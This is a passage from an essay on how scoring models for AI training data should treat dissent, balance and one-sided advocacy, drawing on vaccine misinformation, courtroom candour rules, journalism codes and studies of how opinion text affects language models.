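A September 2026 copy of the page still includes the sentence stating that the claim is not evidence-based. CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s rhetoric and the expanding measles outbreak*, a commentary from about a year after the WHO review, describes the same wording.

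A scorer that relied on the CDC would have classed the claim as settled on 18 November 2025 and as open two days later, though the evidence was the same on both days. It would then have started taking points off the vaccine explainer. If anything, the evidence had become stronger that July, when Hviid and colleagues published a study of more than 1.2 million Danish children that found no association between the aluminium in vaccines and autism. The WHO made the opposite error on airborne spread by keeping its position when the evidence changed.

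When an official position changes, a scorer should look for a new finding that prompted the change and check whether other expert bodies have changed their positions too. If there is no such finding, the scorer should not change the claim's status. Simple text matching would also fail on the CDC page, because its heading contradicts the text under it.

Counting sources won't solve the problem either. Angela Rasmussen, a virologist who co-edits the journal *Vaccine*, told KFF Health News that people would cite the revised page as evidence. A scorer might then find hundreds of pages that cast doubt on vaccines without noticing that they all rely on this one.

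### Why admit poorly supported ideas at all?

Many challenges to a consensus fail, but that doesn't justify discarding them all. Gerken opposes a ban on reporting untested ideas and minority hypotheses, and suggests that to be reported, a hypothesis should need only the potential to become reliably based. The bacterial theory of ulcers met that condition in 1984, because doctors could test it by giving patients antibiotics.

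Testing an unlikely idea can also strengthen the accepted one. If researchers look for a side effect they don't expect and fail to find it, they have better grounds for calling the drug safe.

Gerken's condition doesn't protect an idea forever. The suspicion about the MMR vaccine deserved a test after 1998, but researchers have since tested it dozens of times, so an article that presents it today as a promising new hypothesis is misleading. Gerken also accepts that some kinds of dissent belong in scientific debate but not in science reporting. A speculative argument that suits a specialist journal could mislead parents if it appeared in a vaccination guide.

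The opposing worry is that people can manufacture doubt. Gerken quotes a 2018 letter to the Guardian in which 57 politicians, scientists and writers complained that balance creates a false equivalence between a scientific consensus and a well-funded lobby that exists to sow doubt. Cigarette companies had set the pattern in 1954, when they ran an advertisement in hundreds of American newspapers telling readers that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities disagreed about them, and that nobody had proved smoking was one. They also promised to pay for more research. A dissenting scientist could honestly do each of these things in an article, so a scorer can't recognise manufactured doubt by its form alone, and usually can't see who paid for the document either.

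### What does fair dissent look like?

But a scorer can check how a document treats the view it disputes. Four features seem most useful, and the CDC page shows how each can go wrong.

**It states the prevailing view accurately.** The CDC page correctly reports the reviewers' verdict on the MMR vaccine, but it also says that health agencies told people vaccines don't cause autism "to prevent vaccine hesitancy". This replaces the agencies' evidence with a motive, much as the homeschooling parent did with the teachers.

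**The document should make clear that its view is a minority one.** The CDC page doesn't tell readers that the main medical bodies reject its position, and says instead that health authorities have "ignored" studies supporting a link. A dissenter can also boast of being in the minority, for instance by comparing himself to Galileo, so credit should go to a document that tells readers where most experts stand and why.

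**A fair dissenting document deals with the strongest evidence against it.** The page mentions that the Danish study found no increased risk overall, but then points to a table in the study's supplement, where each extra milligram of aluminium was associated with a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome among children born in certain years. A fair page would also have mentioned that the secondary analyses included more than 540 comparisons, about 27 of which would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold even if aluminium had no effect.

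**A fair dissenting document claims no more than its data allow and holds both sides to the same standard.** The page faults the MMR studies for observing children rather than assigning them to groups at random. Yet it supports a link by citing a study that only compared trends in autism cases and vaccine aluminium, a much weaker method. Marshall and Warren set a better example by claiming only that their proposed cause "might be an important factor".

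A skilled propagandist could imitate all four, but doing so would be self-defeating. The cigarette companies would have had to tell readers about the studies linking smoking to cancer, explain why researchers found them convincing, and admit how little contrary evidence they had. Many readers would have finished that advertisement more worried about smoking than before.

Even a short letter to the editor has room for "most doctors disagree with me".

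### Three ways to score dissent

One policy is to score dissent by the same rule as any other argument, but the result depends on the rule. If every document may ignore the view it rejects, a page claiming that the MMR vaccine causes autism scores as well as an explainer that denies it. If every document must give readers an accurate idea of how well supported each view is, that page fails, because it hides the view that nearly all the evidence supports. The second rule doesn't penalise disagreement itself; dissenters have more to report under it only because there is more evidence on the other side.

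A stricter policy would demand extra evidence from dissenters, such as a published trial, or cap their scores. This would stop a good deal of manufactured doubt, but every mislabelled claim would do more harm. An annotator that relied on official statements in spring 2020 would have capped even the most careful articles on airborne spread, and a filter might then have removed them. A model trained on what remained could become more confident in the mistake, and would be a worse annotator as a result. A wrong label does less harm under the four features, because a writer who explained why the WHO thought the virus wasn't airborne, and then why that reasoning was weak, would have met them however the annotator labelled the claim.

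The remaining option is to separate fairness from accuracy, so that a wrong conclusion doesn't by itself lower the fairness score. Wakefield's 1998 paper shows why this is useful. He and his colleagues wrote that they had not proved an association between the vaccine and the condition they described, which sounds cautious. He was much less cautious at the press conference, where he recommended separate vaccines instead of the combined one. The data were also unsound, which nobody could have seen from the text. A fairness scorer would probably have given the paper a respectable score, so the warning has to come from a separate record that the *Lancet* retracted it in 2010.

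Scoring fairness and accuracy separately works well with the second version of the even-handed policy. The fairness score still depends on the state of the evidence, but the scientist's essay can earn a high one without proving its case. A developer choosing medical texts may still exclude the essay for being wrong, and the record will show that accuracy was the reason.

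## Must every document be balanced, or only the collection?

On an open question, such as whether to adopt a carbon tax, readers need to hear more than one side, but not necessarily from the same writer. If a training collection contains a one-sided op-ed for the tax and other documents that argue against it, a developer could leave the op-ed alone and look for balance in the collection as a whole. The argument for doing so has four premises.

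1. Some documents exist to argue one side, so one-sidedness alone isn't a fault in them.
2. A group of one-sided documents can inform an audience at least as well as a balanced document can.
3. Somebody actually makes the case for the other side.
4. The audience encounters both cases and can compare them.

People who defend advocacy usually argue for the first two premises and take the others for granted.

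### When is one-sidedness a fault?

In *One-Sided Arguments* (1999), the philosopher Douglas Walton defines bias as one-sided advocacy of a point of view. He thinks it is normal in everyday argument and harmful only in an exchange that ought to be balanced. Whether an exchange ought to be balanced depends on the type of dialogue. In an inquiry, people work together to find out whether a claim can be proved, so holding back contrary evidence defeats the purpose. In open persuasion, one person argues for a claim and another raises doubts, and neither has to make the other's case. Negotiation is similar, since nobody expects a union to list the reasons for a smaller pay rise.

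An argument becomes a problem when it shifts from one type of dialogue to another without the audience noticing. The campaign page among the test documents does this by offering readers information and then giving them advocacy. On Walton's account, the same arguments would be acceptable in a labelled op-ed. A scorer therefore has to work out which type of dialogue a page belongs to. This is harder on the web than in a conversation because the writer and the reader may understand the page differently. A blogger who reviews a free phone may see the review as promotion, while readers take it as a test.

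The philosopher Peter Suber takes a stricter view in *The One-Sidedness Fallacy*. He calls it a fallacy to give reasons for a thesis without considering the reasons against it, and observes that it is easy to say something in favour of almost any thesis. He is right that a reader shouldn't settle an open question after reading one essay, but that doesn't mean the essay's writer did anything wrong. Jan Albert van Laar points out that people call discussions and bodies of evidence one-sided, as well as arguments. A one-sided essay can be part of a two-sided discussion, and a reader who follows the whole discussion hears the reasons against the essay's thesis.

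### Can partisans inform an audience better than neutral writers?

Courts in the English-speaking world rely on partisans. In an adversary system, as *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* (Freedman, 1998) describes it, each side presents its view of the facts and the law to an impartial and fairly passive judge or jury. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the best-known argument that this helps the court reach the right answer. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), he argued that people who investigate a case alone tend to settle early on a familiar explanation and then interpret the rest of the evidence in light of it. Two opposing advocates keep competing explanations under consideration until the judge has heard everything.

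Freedman gives an example of what can happen without a partisan. At a treason trial in communist Bulgaria, the defence lawyer told the court that the defence must help the prosecution find the objective truth, then ridiculed his client's defence. The court convicted the client, who was executed, and the authorities later found the verdict was wrong. Partisans can also improve the evidence on the other side. In one American community, defence lawyers in drug cases kept pointing out that the prosecution relied on a single police officer's word. After four acquittals, the police began using hidden transmitters and marked money.

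Freedman defends the adversary system mostly as a protection for individual rights and dignity. That defence doesn't apply to a training collection, where nobody is on trial. A developer can use only the claim that opposing advocates give a decision-maker better information.

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested part of that claim. They had 104 first-year law students act as lawyers in an invented case about whether a stabbing was self-defence. The students bought facts and chose which to pass on to the judge. The researchers told half the students to serve a client, and offered them more money if the client won. They told the rest to help the judge reach a fair decision. They also controlled how many of the facts favoured each side.

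| Lawyers | Evidence they found | Evidence the judge received |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutral lawyers | 25–75 | About 25–75 |
| Two opposing partisans | 50–50 | About 50–50 |
| Two opposing partisans | 25–75 | About 36–64 |
| One partisan and one neutral lawyer | 50–50 | 60–40 in the partisan's favour |

The partisans passed on almost nothing that hurt their clients. Their biases cancelled out when the evidence was evenly split, but when it was lopsided, the lawyer with the weaker case searched harder. Among students facing another partisan, those with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts on average, compared with 17 for those with the stronger case. The judge therefore saw a closer contest than the evidence justified. Lind and colleagues note that this could be useful if the lawyers found unrepresentative facts first, but if the first facts were representative, it hides the strength of the better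 case. Opposing partisans also gave the judge no more distinct facts than neutral lawyers did, which counts against a common claim for the adversary system.

The experiment used students and one invented case, and it measured what reached the judge, not whether judges decided correctly. Still, it suggests that opposing advocates suit open questions much better than settled ones. A collection with one strong essay for each side of a settled question could create a false balance even if neither essay does so on its own.

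Media policy makes a similar distinction. Internal pluralism means a single outlet presents a range of views, and external pluralism means the range comes from many outlets that may each take a side. Britain uses both. Its newspapers can campaign for a party, but the broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, requires broadcasters to treat political controversies with due impartiality.

Even Ofcom doesn't require every programme to be balanced. A broadcaster can achieve impartiality over a series of programmes, as long as they are linked, deal with the same or related issues within an appropriate period and aim at a similar audience. The broadcaster should normally tell the audience about the link. These conditions make it more likely that people who hear one side will also hear the other.

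The Fairness Doctrine, which applied to American broadcasters from 1949 to 1987, likewise looked at a station's overall programming. The regulator abandoned it partly on the grounds that stations were avoiding controversial subjects so they wouldn't have to broadcast replies. A strict fairness filter could similarly leave a training collection with less material about controversial subjects.

### What if nobody answers?

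A court makes sure somebody speaks for a person accused of a serious crime, but Freedman notes that people in civil cases don't necessarily get a lawyer at public expense. On the web, nobody appoints an opposing advocate, so an industry may publish hundreds of pages against a proposed rule while the people the rule would protect publish almost nothing. In Lind and colleagues' experiment, a single partisan shifted evenly split evidence to 60–40 even though a neutral lawyer also presented facts. Without the neutral lawyer, nearly everything the judge received would have favoured the partisan's client.

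A good reply may also exist without reaching the same readers. Lewiński (2016), in *Where is the Reasonable?*, uses an example from the argumentation scholar Jean Goodwin, in which a shopper hears that a light bulb "lasts a lot longer". Suppose it lasts 10% longer than a standard bulb. That seems like a reason to buy it, but if competing bulbs last 30% longer, it is a reason to buy one of those instead. A shopper who hears only the first sales pitch can't tell which bulb to buy, even if the pitch is entirely true.

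Lewiński defends advocacy as a way of making decisions, but only in a well-designed exchange. In his procedure, the participants first agree on the problem, the goal and the criteria for judging a solution. They then gather all the proposals, and each proposal's supporters defend it against the others. He cites Grasso's suggestion that such advocacy would produce almost the same results as a well-run joint inquiry, because the advocates hear every voice and the inquirers consider every option. Op-eds on the web follow no such procedure, and their writers may not even agree on what the problem is.

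Advocates can't be relied on to notice the gap themselves. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article on American legal procedure, suggests that playing an adversarial role skews people's beliefs and their interpretation of the evidence towards that role. A columnist who has argued for a carbon tax for ten years may sincerely think the objections are too weak to mention.

For human readers, the argument for balancing only the collection is often weak, because someone who reaches an op-ed through a search engine may never read anything else about the tax.

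### Does a model encounter both sides?

A language model is in a better position than that reader because it learns from the whole collection. If the collection includes a good case for the tax and a good case against it, the model will be trained on both, whereas a newspaper can't guarantee that its readers will see both.

A judge hears both sides of a case together, but a model may see an op-ed and the reply to it billions of tokens apart, because developers normally shuffle documents before training. Often nothing shows that the two are related. The model learns to predict the next token in each, and this training doesn't require it to weigh one against the other. It could learn to state both cases well, or it could favour the one that appears more often.

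Preparing the text can cause further problems. Software that extracts the main text of a web page may remove the "Opinion" heading that made the page's one-sidedness acceptable. Duplicates also distort the mix. If a hundred sites republish a press release and the developer doesn't remove the copies, one organisation's view counts a hundred times.

### What would a filter do to 1,000 opinion documents?

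Suppose a collection contains 1,000 opinion documents about homeschooling, 600 in favour and 400 against, and 85% ignore the other side, the share that Habernal and Gurevych found in their corpus. A rule that every document must mention an opposing view would remove 850 documents.

The filter's effect on the mix of views depends on which writers ignore the other side. If supporters and opponents do so equally often, the filter keeps 90 documents in favour and 60 against, and the proportions stay the same. But parents who homeschool probably hear the objection about contact with other children all the time, so more of them may think to answer it. Suppose 80% of the supporters and 92.5% of the opponents ignore the other side, which still adds up to 850 documents.

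| | In favour | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| After filtering, equal rates of omission | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| After filtering, unequal rates of omission | 120 | 30 | 80% |

With unequal rates, a rule meant to make the collection fairer has turned a 60–40 split into an 80–20 split. A developer who looked only at average fairness scores would see an improvement.

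The rates in this example are invented, and on another question the bias could run the other way. But it seems likely that people who challenge a common practice usually have to say what they are challenging, while people who defend it can take it for granted. A filter that requires documents to mention the other side would then favour challengers, whether or not they had the better arguments.

The developer could instead measure the mix directly. An annotator model would record which question each document addresses and which position it takes, and the developer would count the documents on each side. In the homeschooling example, 600 would be supporting and 400 opposing. To balance them, the developer could drop 200 of the supporting documents, or keep all 1,000 and show the model each opposing document one and a half times on average. Either way, the developer would lose far fewer documents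 than with the filter.

The right split is sometimes uneven. The proportionality gap from the section on due weight compares a view's share of the space with its share of support among informed people. It also works for a collection if we count documents instead of words. If 55% of informed people favoured allowing homeschooling with few restrictions, and the supporting documents argued for that policy, the original collection would have a gap of 0.05 and the unevenly filtered one a gap of 0.25. On a settled claim, the mix should follow the evidence, so the developer has no reason to look for more articles claiming that the MMR vaccine causes autism.

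Counting positions has problems of its own:

- The counts have to be separate for each question. A collection with 1,000 left-wing documents about the climate and 1,000 right-wing documents about immigration looks politically balanced, but it gives only one side of each debate.
- Equal numbers can hide unequal quality, for example if one side has 400 careful essays and the other has 400 angry comments.
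- Many questions come up in only a handful of documents, too few for the mix to mean much.
- The annotator may misread a writer's position.

Balancing the collection also can't replace scoring individual documents. If a homeschooling parent invents foolish motives for teachers, adding an essay by a teacher doesn't make the parent's essay any fairer. Omission is different, because another document can supply what the first one left out. So it makes sense to check each document for misrepresentation and to look for missing positions mainly across the collection, though documents in some genres should meet a higher standard.

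### How does opinion text affect a model?

A filter that removes most one-sided writing may also remove useful training material. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) sorted web text with an automatic classifier and trained separate models on different kinds, such as news, how-to guides, advertising and opinion. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens. They compared the models' average accuracy on nine benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge.

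| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 0.457 |
| How-to guides | 0.447 |
| Opinion, including reviews, opinion blogs and sermons | 0.447 |
| Wikis and other information pages | 0.437 |
| News articles | 0.418 |
| Advertising and commercial pages | 0.393 |

Models trained on opinion text did surprisingly well, particularly on questions about common sense and social situations. Adding opinion to a mix of instructions, descriptions and pages that combined instruction with information also helped. When opinion made up a quarter of the mix and the total amount of training stayed the same, the score rose from 0.466 to 0.475, the best result in the study.

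This is a reason to keep opinion writing, but it is weak evidence about one-sidedness. The opinion category includes reviews that weigh good points against bad ones. Advertising is about as one-sided as text gets, and it produced one of the weakest models. The poor result for news doesn't show that balanced reporting is bad for models either, because Myntti and colleagues didn't measure whether the articles were balanced. They trained only one model on each mix, so a difference as small as 0.01 could be partly due to chance. The benchmarks measured the models' abilities, not the positions expressed in their output.

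An older study did look at positions. In *From Pretraining Data to Political Biases*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) trained two early language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, further on news or Reddit posts from the left, the centre or the right. They then tested the models on the 62 statements in the Political Compass, a questionnaire about economic and social views. The models' answers generally moved towards the slant of the extra text, though most shifts were small.

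The slant also affected hate speech detection. After further training on that task, the models trained on left-leaning text were better at spotting attacks on minorities, and those trained on right-leaning text were better at spotting attacks on white people and men. Both models are now very old, but the result supports paying attention to the mix of positions. So does the correlation that Ceron and colleagues found between the stances in training documents and the stances of newer models.

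One-sided text can also be labelled instead of removed. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the source website in front of each document for most of the training and left it out at the end. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way performed as well as an ordinary one with a third less data. Adding Wikipedia's address to a prompt also made harmful output less likely, which suggests that the model had learned to connect a source with a way of writing.

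Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing trust in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned models on statements with one of two tags. One tag marked statements that fitted the rest of the training data, and the other marked statements that didn't. When the models later trained on new statements, they learned more from those with the reliable tag. A label such as "opinion" or "press release" might similarly help a model treat claims as coming from an advocate, but neither study tested labels of that kind.

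### What remains untested?

None of these training studies varied how documents treat opposing views while keeping everything else the same. So it isn't known whether a model learns more from one balanced article than from two one-sided articles that together make the same points, or whether falsely balanced documents make a model treat settled claims as open. The experiments by Koehler and others show an effect on people, but people may react to a format in ways that a model doesn't.

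A direct test seems practical. Researchers could pick several dozen settled but fairly obscure claims and train otherwise identical models, each on a different set of documents about them: short explainers, articles split evenly between the two sides, pairs of opposing one-sided essays, or articles that state the losing case accurately and then rebut it. They would then ask each model whether the claims are true and how much experts agree on them.

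Obscure claims would suit this test better than famous ones, because a model that has learned from thousands of pages about the MMR vaccine may not change its answer after a few more. The test might not need much text, since about 1% of the training text was enough in the experiment by Tice and colleagues.

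## What do legal briefs, op-eds and advocacy still owe their readers?

A balanced collection can include an objection that one document leaves out, but that document can still mislead readers about the law, its own evidence or who paid for it. Lawyers, journalists, publicists and fundraisers have written down many of their rules about which omissions they will tolerate, and a scorer can use these rules to identify material omissions. An omission is material if the genre's rules require the writer to include the missing information and that information could change a reader's judgement.

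### What must a lawyer tell the court?

An advocate's job is to present the client's case as strongly as the law allows. Most American lawyers work under some version of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, and Rule 3.3 covers candour towards courts. The text in Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal* is typical. A lawyer may not knowingly:

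- make a false statement of fact or law to the court, or leave an important earlier one uncorrected;
- fail to disclose legal authority in the controlling jurisdiction that is directly adverse to the client, if the opposing lawyer hasn't disclosed it;
- offer evidence that the lawyer knows to be false.

The official comment, which the Nebraska Judicial Branch publishes with its own version of the rule, says a lawyer needn't give a "disinterested exposition of the law". But a lawyer must disclose adverse authority even when the other side has overlooked it, as ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority* points out.

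The duty covers law much more than facts, partly because a judge who misses a binding decision may get the law wrong for people outside the case, while the parties can usually look for the facts themselves.

Around 1980 a commission of the bar association proposed a broader duty to disclose, covering any authority that would probably have a substantial effect on an important issue. According to *Playing with Fire* (Stanchi, 2008), opponents thought it would turn the client's champion into a servant of the public, and predicted that lawyers would routinely ignore it. They had some reason to expect this, since 93% of Washington, D.C., lawyers in a 1972 survey said they wouldn't disclose adverse authority that the other side had failed to cite, although the association's rules already required disclosure in some cases. Lawyers also break the more basic rule against misstating the law "with alarming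 frequency", according to the Colorado Bar Association (2018). A scorer therefore can't assume that a document is candid just because it is a brief.

Advocates owe more disclosure when no opponent is there to answer them. In an ex parte proceeding, a judge hears only one side, for example because a client needs an emergency order. University of Houston Law Center's *Rule 3.03 Candor Toward the Tribunal* requires Texas lawyers in these proceedings to also disclose any unprivileged fact they reasonably believe the judge needs for an informed decision. This partly makes up for the missing opponent. Someone who reads a single advocacy page is in much the same position as that judge, but usually has no such rule to protect them.

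### What may a brief leave out?

Suppose a tenant slips on an icy staircase shared by several flats and sues the landlord. The landlord's lawyer files a brief asking the judge to reject the claim without a trial, arguing that tenants are responsible for watching out for ice. She also knows six things that the tenant's lawyer hasn't mentioned.

| What the landlord's lawyer knows | May her brief leave it out? |
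|---|---|
| The state's supreme court has held landlords liable for ice on shared stairs | No, but she may argue that the facts of that case were different |
| A city ordinance makes landlords clear ice from shared stairs | No |
| Another trial judge in the state ruled for a tenant in a similar case | Yes, because that ruling doesn't bind this judge |
| A neighbouring state's supreme court ruled for a tenant | Yes, for the same reason |
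| The lease promises snow clearing, which would give the tenant a second argument | Yes |
| A neighbour says she warned the landlord about the ice | Usually, but the brief can't say that nobody warned him |

The ordinance counts because "legal authority" includes statutes, ordinances, regulations and administrative rulings as well as court decisions, as *The Duty of Candor* (Bayer, 2008) explains. The other trial judge's ruling doesn't count because the duty covers only authority that controls the particular court, according to a North Carolina State Bar opinion. As for the lease, *Confidentiality* (Spahn, 2016) notes that lawyers generally have to stay silent when the opposing lawyer misses an important argument. Telling the tenant's lawyer about it would betray the client.

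Whether a lawyer must disclose an adverse authority can depend on the jurisdiction. The D.C. Bar publishes a version of the rule that requires disclosure only if the authority also settles a question in the case. The phrase "directly adverse" leaves room for judgement too, since a lawyer may persuade herself that a damaging decision is about a different issue. In a 1949 opinion, the American Bar Association suggested asking whether a judge who later found the decision would feel misled by the lawyer's silence. This is also a good test for omissions in other genres, with the reader in place of the judge.

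This test is hard to apply from the text of a brief alone, because the scorer would have to know which decisions bind the court, which ones the lawyer knew about and which ones the opponent had already cited. If the tenant's lawyer had cited the supreme court decision, the landlord's lawyer could have ignored it without breaking this rule. So a brief that doesn't mention adverse authority shouldn't lose points unless the scorer has evidence that it omitted some that the lawyer had to disclose. The fourth test document visibly follows the rule, because it cites a harmful decision and distinguishes it.

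### Does candour hurt the client?

Many lawyers volunteer more damaging facts than the rules require because they think it helps them win. Others think it backfires because jurors expect lawyers to present the best case possible, and so infer that a damaging fact must be important if the side it hurts brings it up. Stanchi reviewed the research to find out who was right.

In a study comparing styles of brief, James Stratman had lawyers record their thoughts while they wrote briefs in a Pennsylvania appeal over whether a mining company had to deposit its fines before challenging them. Court clerks then recorded their thoughts as they read the briefs. The briefs were mostly one-sided, and the clerks eventually dismissed about 70% of the supporting cases as irrelevant or inapplicable.

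Stanchi doubts that one-sidedness alone explains this. The company's lawyer had quoted the lower court out of context and attacked it for things it hadn't clearly said. He also pointed out a difference between two earlier cases and his own without explaining why it mattered. The clerks may have been reacting to the misrepresentation and weak argument. The study also covered only one case.

In one experiment with mock jurors, the family of a shipyard worker claimed that asbestos had caused his fatal lung cancer. Their expert had relied on medical records, but had testified at an earlier trial that this method wasn't scientifically valid. When the expert brought up the earlier testimony himself, 65% of jurors found for the family. Only 43% did when the other side brought it up, although he gave the same explanation in both versions. When nobody mentioned it, 58% did.

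However, advocates sometimes do better by staying silent about a weakness than by volunteering it. In a mock assault trial, jurors were less inclined to think the defendant guilty if his own lawyer revealed his earlier convictions than if the prosecutor did, but least inclined if nobody revealed them. In another experiment, volunteering bad information reduced guilty verdicts only among jurors whom the researchers had distracted, perhaps because those who paid close attention saw it as a tactic.

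Stanchi concludes that disclosing a weakness and rebutting it early is usually good strategy if the lawyer has a good answer. Without one, silence may be better. The profession needs a disclosure rule because lawyers gain most by hiding the court decisions they can't answer.

### What may an op-ed leave out?

Newspapers give opinion writers more freedom to ignore the other side. The Society of Professional Journalists' *SPJ Code of Ethics* (2014), the best-known American code of journalism ethics, tells journalists to label advocacy and commentary, never deliberately distort facts or context, and disclose conflicts of interest they can't avoid. It doesn't require commentators to present opposing arguments.

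In October 2026, 93% of voting SPJ members approved the first revision of the Code of Ethics in 12 years, according to SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026). The 2014 code says that neither speed nor format excuses inaccuracy. In September, before the vote, Pew Research Center's *The Briefing* (2026) quoted a new line saying that speed, technology or medium don't excuse "inaccuracy or unfairness". The code remains voluntary, as Boston 25 News' *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* points out, so it describes good practice but doesn't guarantee it.

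British rules are similar, but a regulator can enforce them. Most national newspapers there follow the Editors' Code, which lets them campaign but requires them to distinguish comment and conjecture from fact. In July 2020 the columnist Toby Young wrote in the Daily Telegraph that the common cold could provide "natural immunity" to COVID-19 and that London was probably approaching herd immunity. The press regulator, IPSO, ruled that these claims were significantly misleading and required the paper to publish a correction. Young could have made an entirely one-sided case against lockdowns without either claim.

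The New York Times applied a similar standard to a 2020 op-ed by Senator Tom Cotton, who wanted to send troops to American cities during riots. After its staff protested, the paper added a note saying the essay should not have appeared. According to the note, editors should have challenged Cotton's overstated claim that police officers had borne the brunt of the violence. Critics thought the editors had looked for faults because the essay was unpopular. Either way, a paper that checks facts only after a protest will probably check some opinions more strictly than others.

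In 2013 the letters editor of the Los Angeles Times explained that the paper didn't print letters saying there was no sign that humans had caused climate change. It would still print letters against climate policies. A scorer needs to make the same distinction between a settled claim and an open question.

These standards are fairly clear about the carbon tax op-ed among the test documents. The writer may leave out the objection that the tax takes a larger share of income from poor households, but she may not say that no economist believes this. If a wind power company pays her, she has to disclose it.

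The hardest omissions to judge concern the writer's own evidence. Suppose she writes that emissions fell by 10% after a country adopted a carbon tax, but leaves out that they fell just as much in neighbouring countries without one. Her figure is true, but it no longer supports the tax once readers know about the neighbours. An op-ed doesn't have to make the opponents' case, so it can omit the objection about poor households, but it does have to include the context without which its own facts would mislead readers.

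### Can readers tell opinion from news?

A label protects readers only if they notice it and know what it means. In 2018 the Pew Research Center asked 5,035 American adults to sort five factual statements from five opinions, such as "democracy is the greatest form of government." Only 26% correctly identified all five factual statements, and 35% correctly identified all five opinions. Guessing would have produced a perfect score on either set about 3% of the time. Both Republicans and Democrats were more likely to call a statement factual if it suited their side.

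The survey tested single sentences without a headline, byline or label, so it doesn't show how many people would mistake a labelled op-ed for a news report. More direct but weaker evidence of what readers want comes from a Society of Professional Journalists ethics survey that was open to the public. Respondents asked for clearer distinctions between news and opinion, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Should Current Events Affect America's Most Influential Journalism Ethics Code?*, but people who volunteer for such a survey are probably unhappier with the press than most.

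In 2021 the New York Times renamed its op-eds "guest essays" because the old term, which originally meant the page opposite the editorials, made little sense on a website.

For a scorer, the quality of the label matters as well as its presence. "Opinion" above the headline is better than "Perspectives" at the foot of the page. A writer can also disclose a stance without a label, in a first sentence such as "Congress should pass a carbon tax this year, and here is why." Readers still see that sentence when software strips the page's heading.

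### What do press releases, campaign reports and fundraising pages owe?

Suppose a charity wants a city to replace its lead water pipes. It publishes a press release, a 40-page report and a donation page. In all three, the charity argues for the same thing and leaves out the city's side, but readers expect something different from each.

The press release can leave out the city's reply because its intended readers are journalists, who should ask the city for comment. But the release must identify its issuer. Under the Public Relations Society of America's code, members must be accurate and reveal the sponsors of the causes they represent. The code also gives an example of lying by omission: a company withholds financial information and so gives a misleading impression of its performance. Publicists may therefore choose what to emphasize, but they may not leave out a fact that would reverse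 the impression they give.

Many websites publish press releases word for word, so ordinary readers see them without a journalist having questioned them. The charity's release might then look like a news story. The site that republished it is mostly at fault, but a scorer sees only the page and should judge it by whether it shows where the text came from.

A charity's campaign report owes readers more because it relies on the authority of research. No common code covers campaign reports, but codes do exist for some of what they contain. If the charity surveyed residents, for example, the code of the American Association for Public Opinion Research calls for disclosing who paid for the survey, how the researchers chose the sample and exactly what they asked. A report that claims to review the evidence on lead in the city's water should also include the tests that found little lead. The charity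 can still leave out the case for spending the money on schools, because that is a different question from the one it claims to have studied.

A charity's fundraising page can be short and emotional. Nobody expects it to discuss the city's budget or mention that another charity might use the money better. But Britain's Code of Fundraising Practice forbids misleading people by exaggerating or leaving out information. The facts that matter most on the page are about the charity itself. If the page shows a sick child and says £20 will buy a water filter, the charity should put the money towards filters and not use it for lobbying without telling donors.

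### Why does hidden sponsorship change the verdict?

Decisions by the US government's auditors in 2004 show how much disclosure matters. The Government Accountability Office reviewed a leaflet, television commercials and ready-made news videos that the health department had produced about a new law on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. It found notable omissions in the leaflet and the commercials, but ruled that they were not illegal propaganda because they identified the government as their source. It ruled against the videos, which gave viewers no way of knowing that the government had made them. One ended with "In Washington, I'm Karen Ryan reporting", although Ryan was working for a public relations contractor.

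Readers who know that a document comes from an advocate can trust it less or look for a reply. They can't make that adjustment if the sponsor is hidden. Presenting the document as neutral does further harm because it suggests that the writer has looked at both sides and reported whatever mattered. Readers of the campaign page among the test documents, for example, will probably think there is no evidence for the other side.

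Someone might object that payment doesn't make an argument worse. In 2005 Doug Bandow, a syndicated columnist, admitted that the lobbyist Jack Abramoff had paid him to write columns that helped Abramoff's clients, and he resigned from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. If Bandow believed every word, his arguments were as good as they would have been without the money.

Readers can judge a columnist's arguments for themselves, but they also rely on the columnist's choice of subject and evidence, which they can't check. They may reasonably assume that an independent columnist picked a topic because it seemed important and would have mentioned a serious problem. US rules on endorsements in advertising follow similar reasoning. A reviewer must disclose a connection with the seller, such as a free phone, if readers wouldn't expect it and it could affect how much they trust the review.

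Readers can miss a sponsor even when it is disclosed. Michelle Amazeen and Bartosz Wojdynski showed 738 American adults a sponsored article styled as a news story, and fewer than one in ten recognised it as advertising. Under the 2014 journalism code, sponsored content should carry a prominent label, and a scorer should hold a small "partner content" tag to the same standard.

A scorer often can't detect hidden funding. Bandow's columns would have looked like any others, and an annotator model shouldn't guess at a writer's funding from the position the writer takes. Advocacy presented as neutral is easier to spot, because the claim to neutrality is in the text. Signs include a title such as "Get the facts", a question-and-answer format in which every answer favours the same policy, and an organisation that calls itself independent but doesn't say who runs it. None of these proves deception,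 since an honest explainer about vaccines might have the first two. The scorer still has to check whether the facts presented are one-sided because the evidence is.

### Is a rebuttal a sign of quality?

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, suggest that honest rebuttals don't make advocacy much less effective. If so, a rubric can reward them without asking writers to work against their own cause. Mike Allen published the first meta-analysis in 1991, and Daniel O'Keefe published a larger one in 1999. Both compare one-sided messages that ignore objections with messages that raise an objection and answer it, which researchers call refutational, and with messages that raise an objection and leave it unanswered.

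O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, summarises the results of the 1999 analysis.

| Compared with a one-sided message | Studies | Average correlation with persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Raises objections and refutes them | 42 | 0.08 |
| Raises objections without refuting them | 65 | −0.05 |

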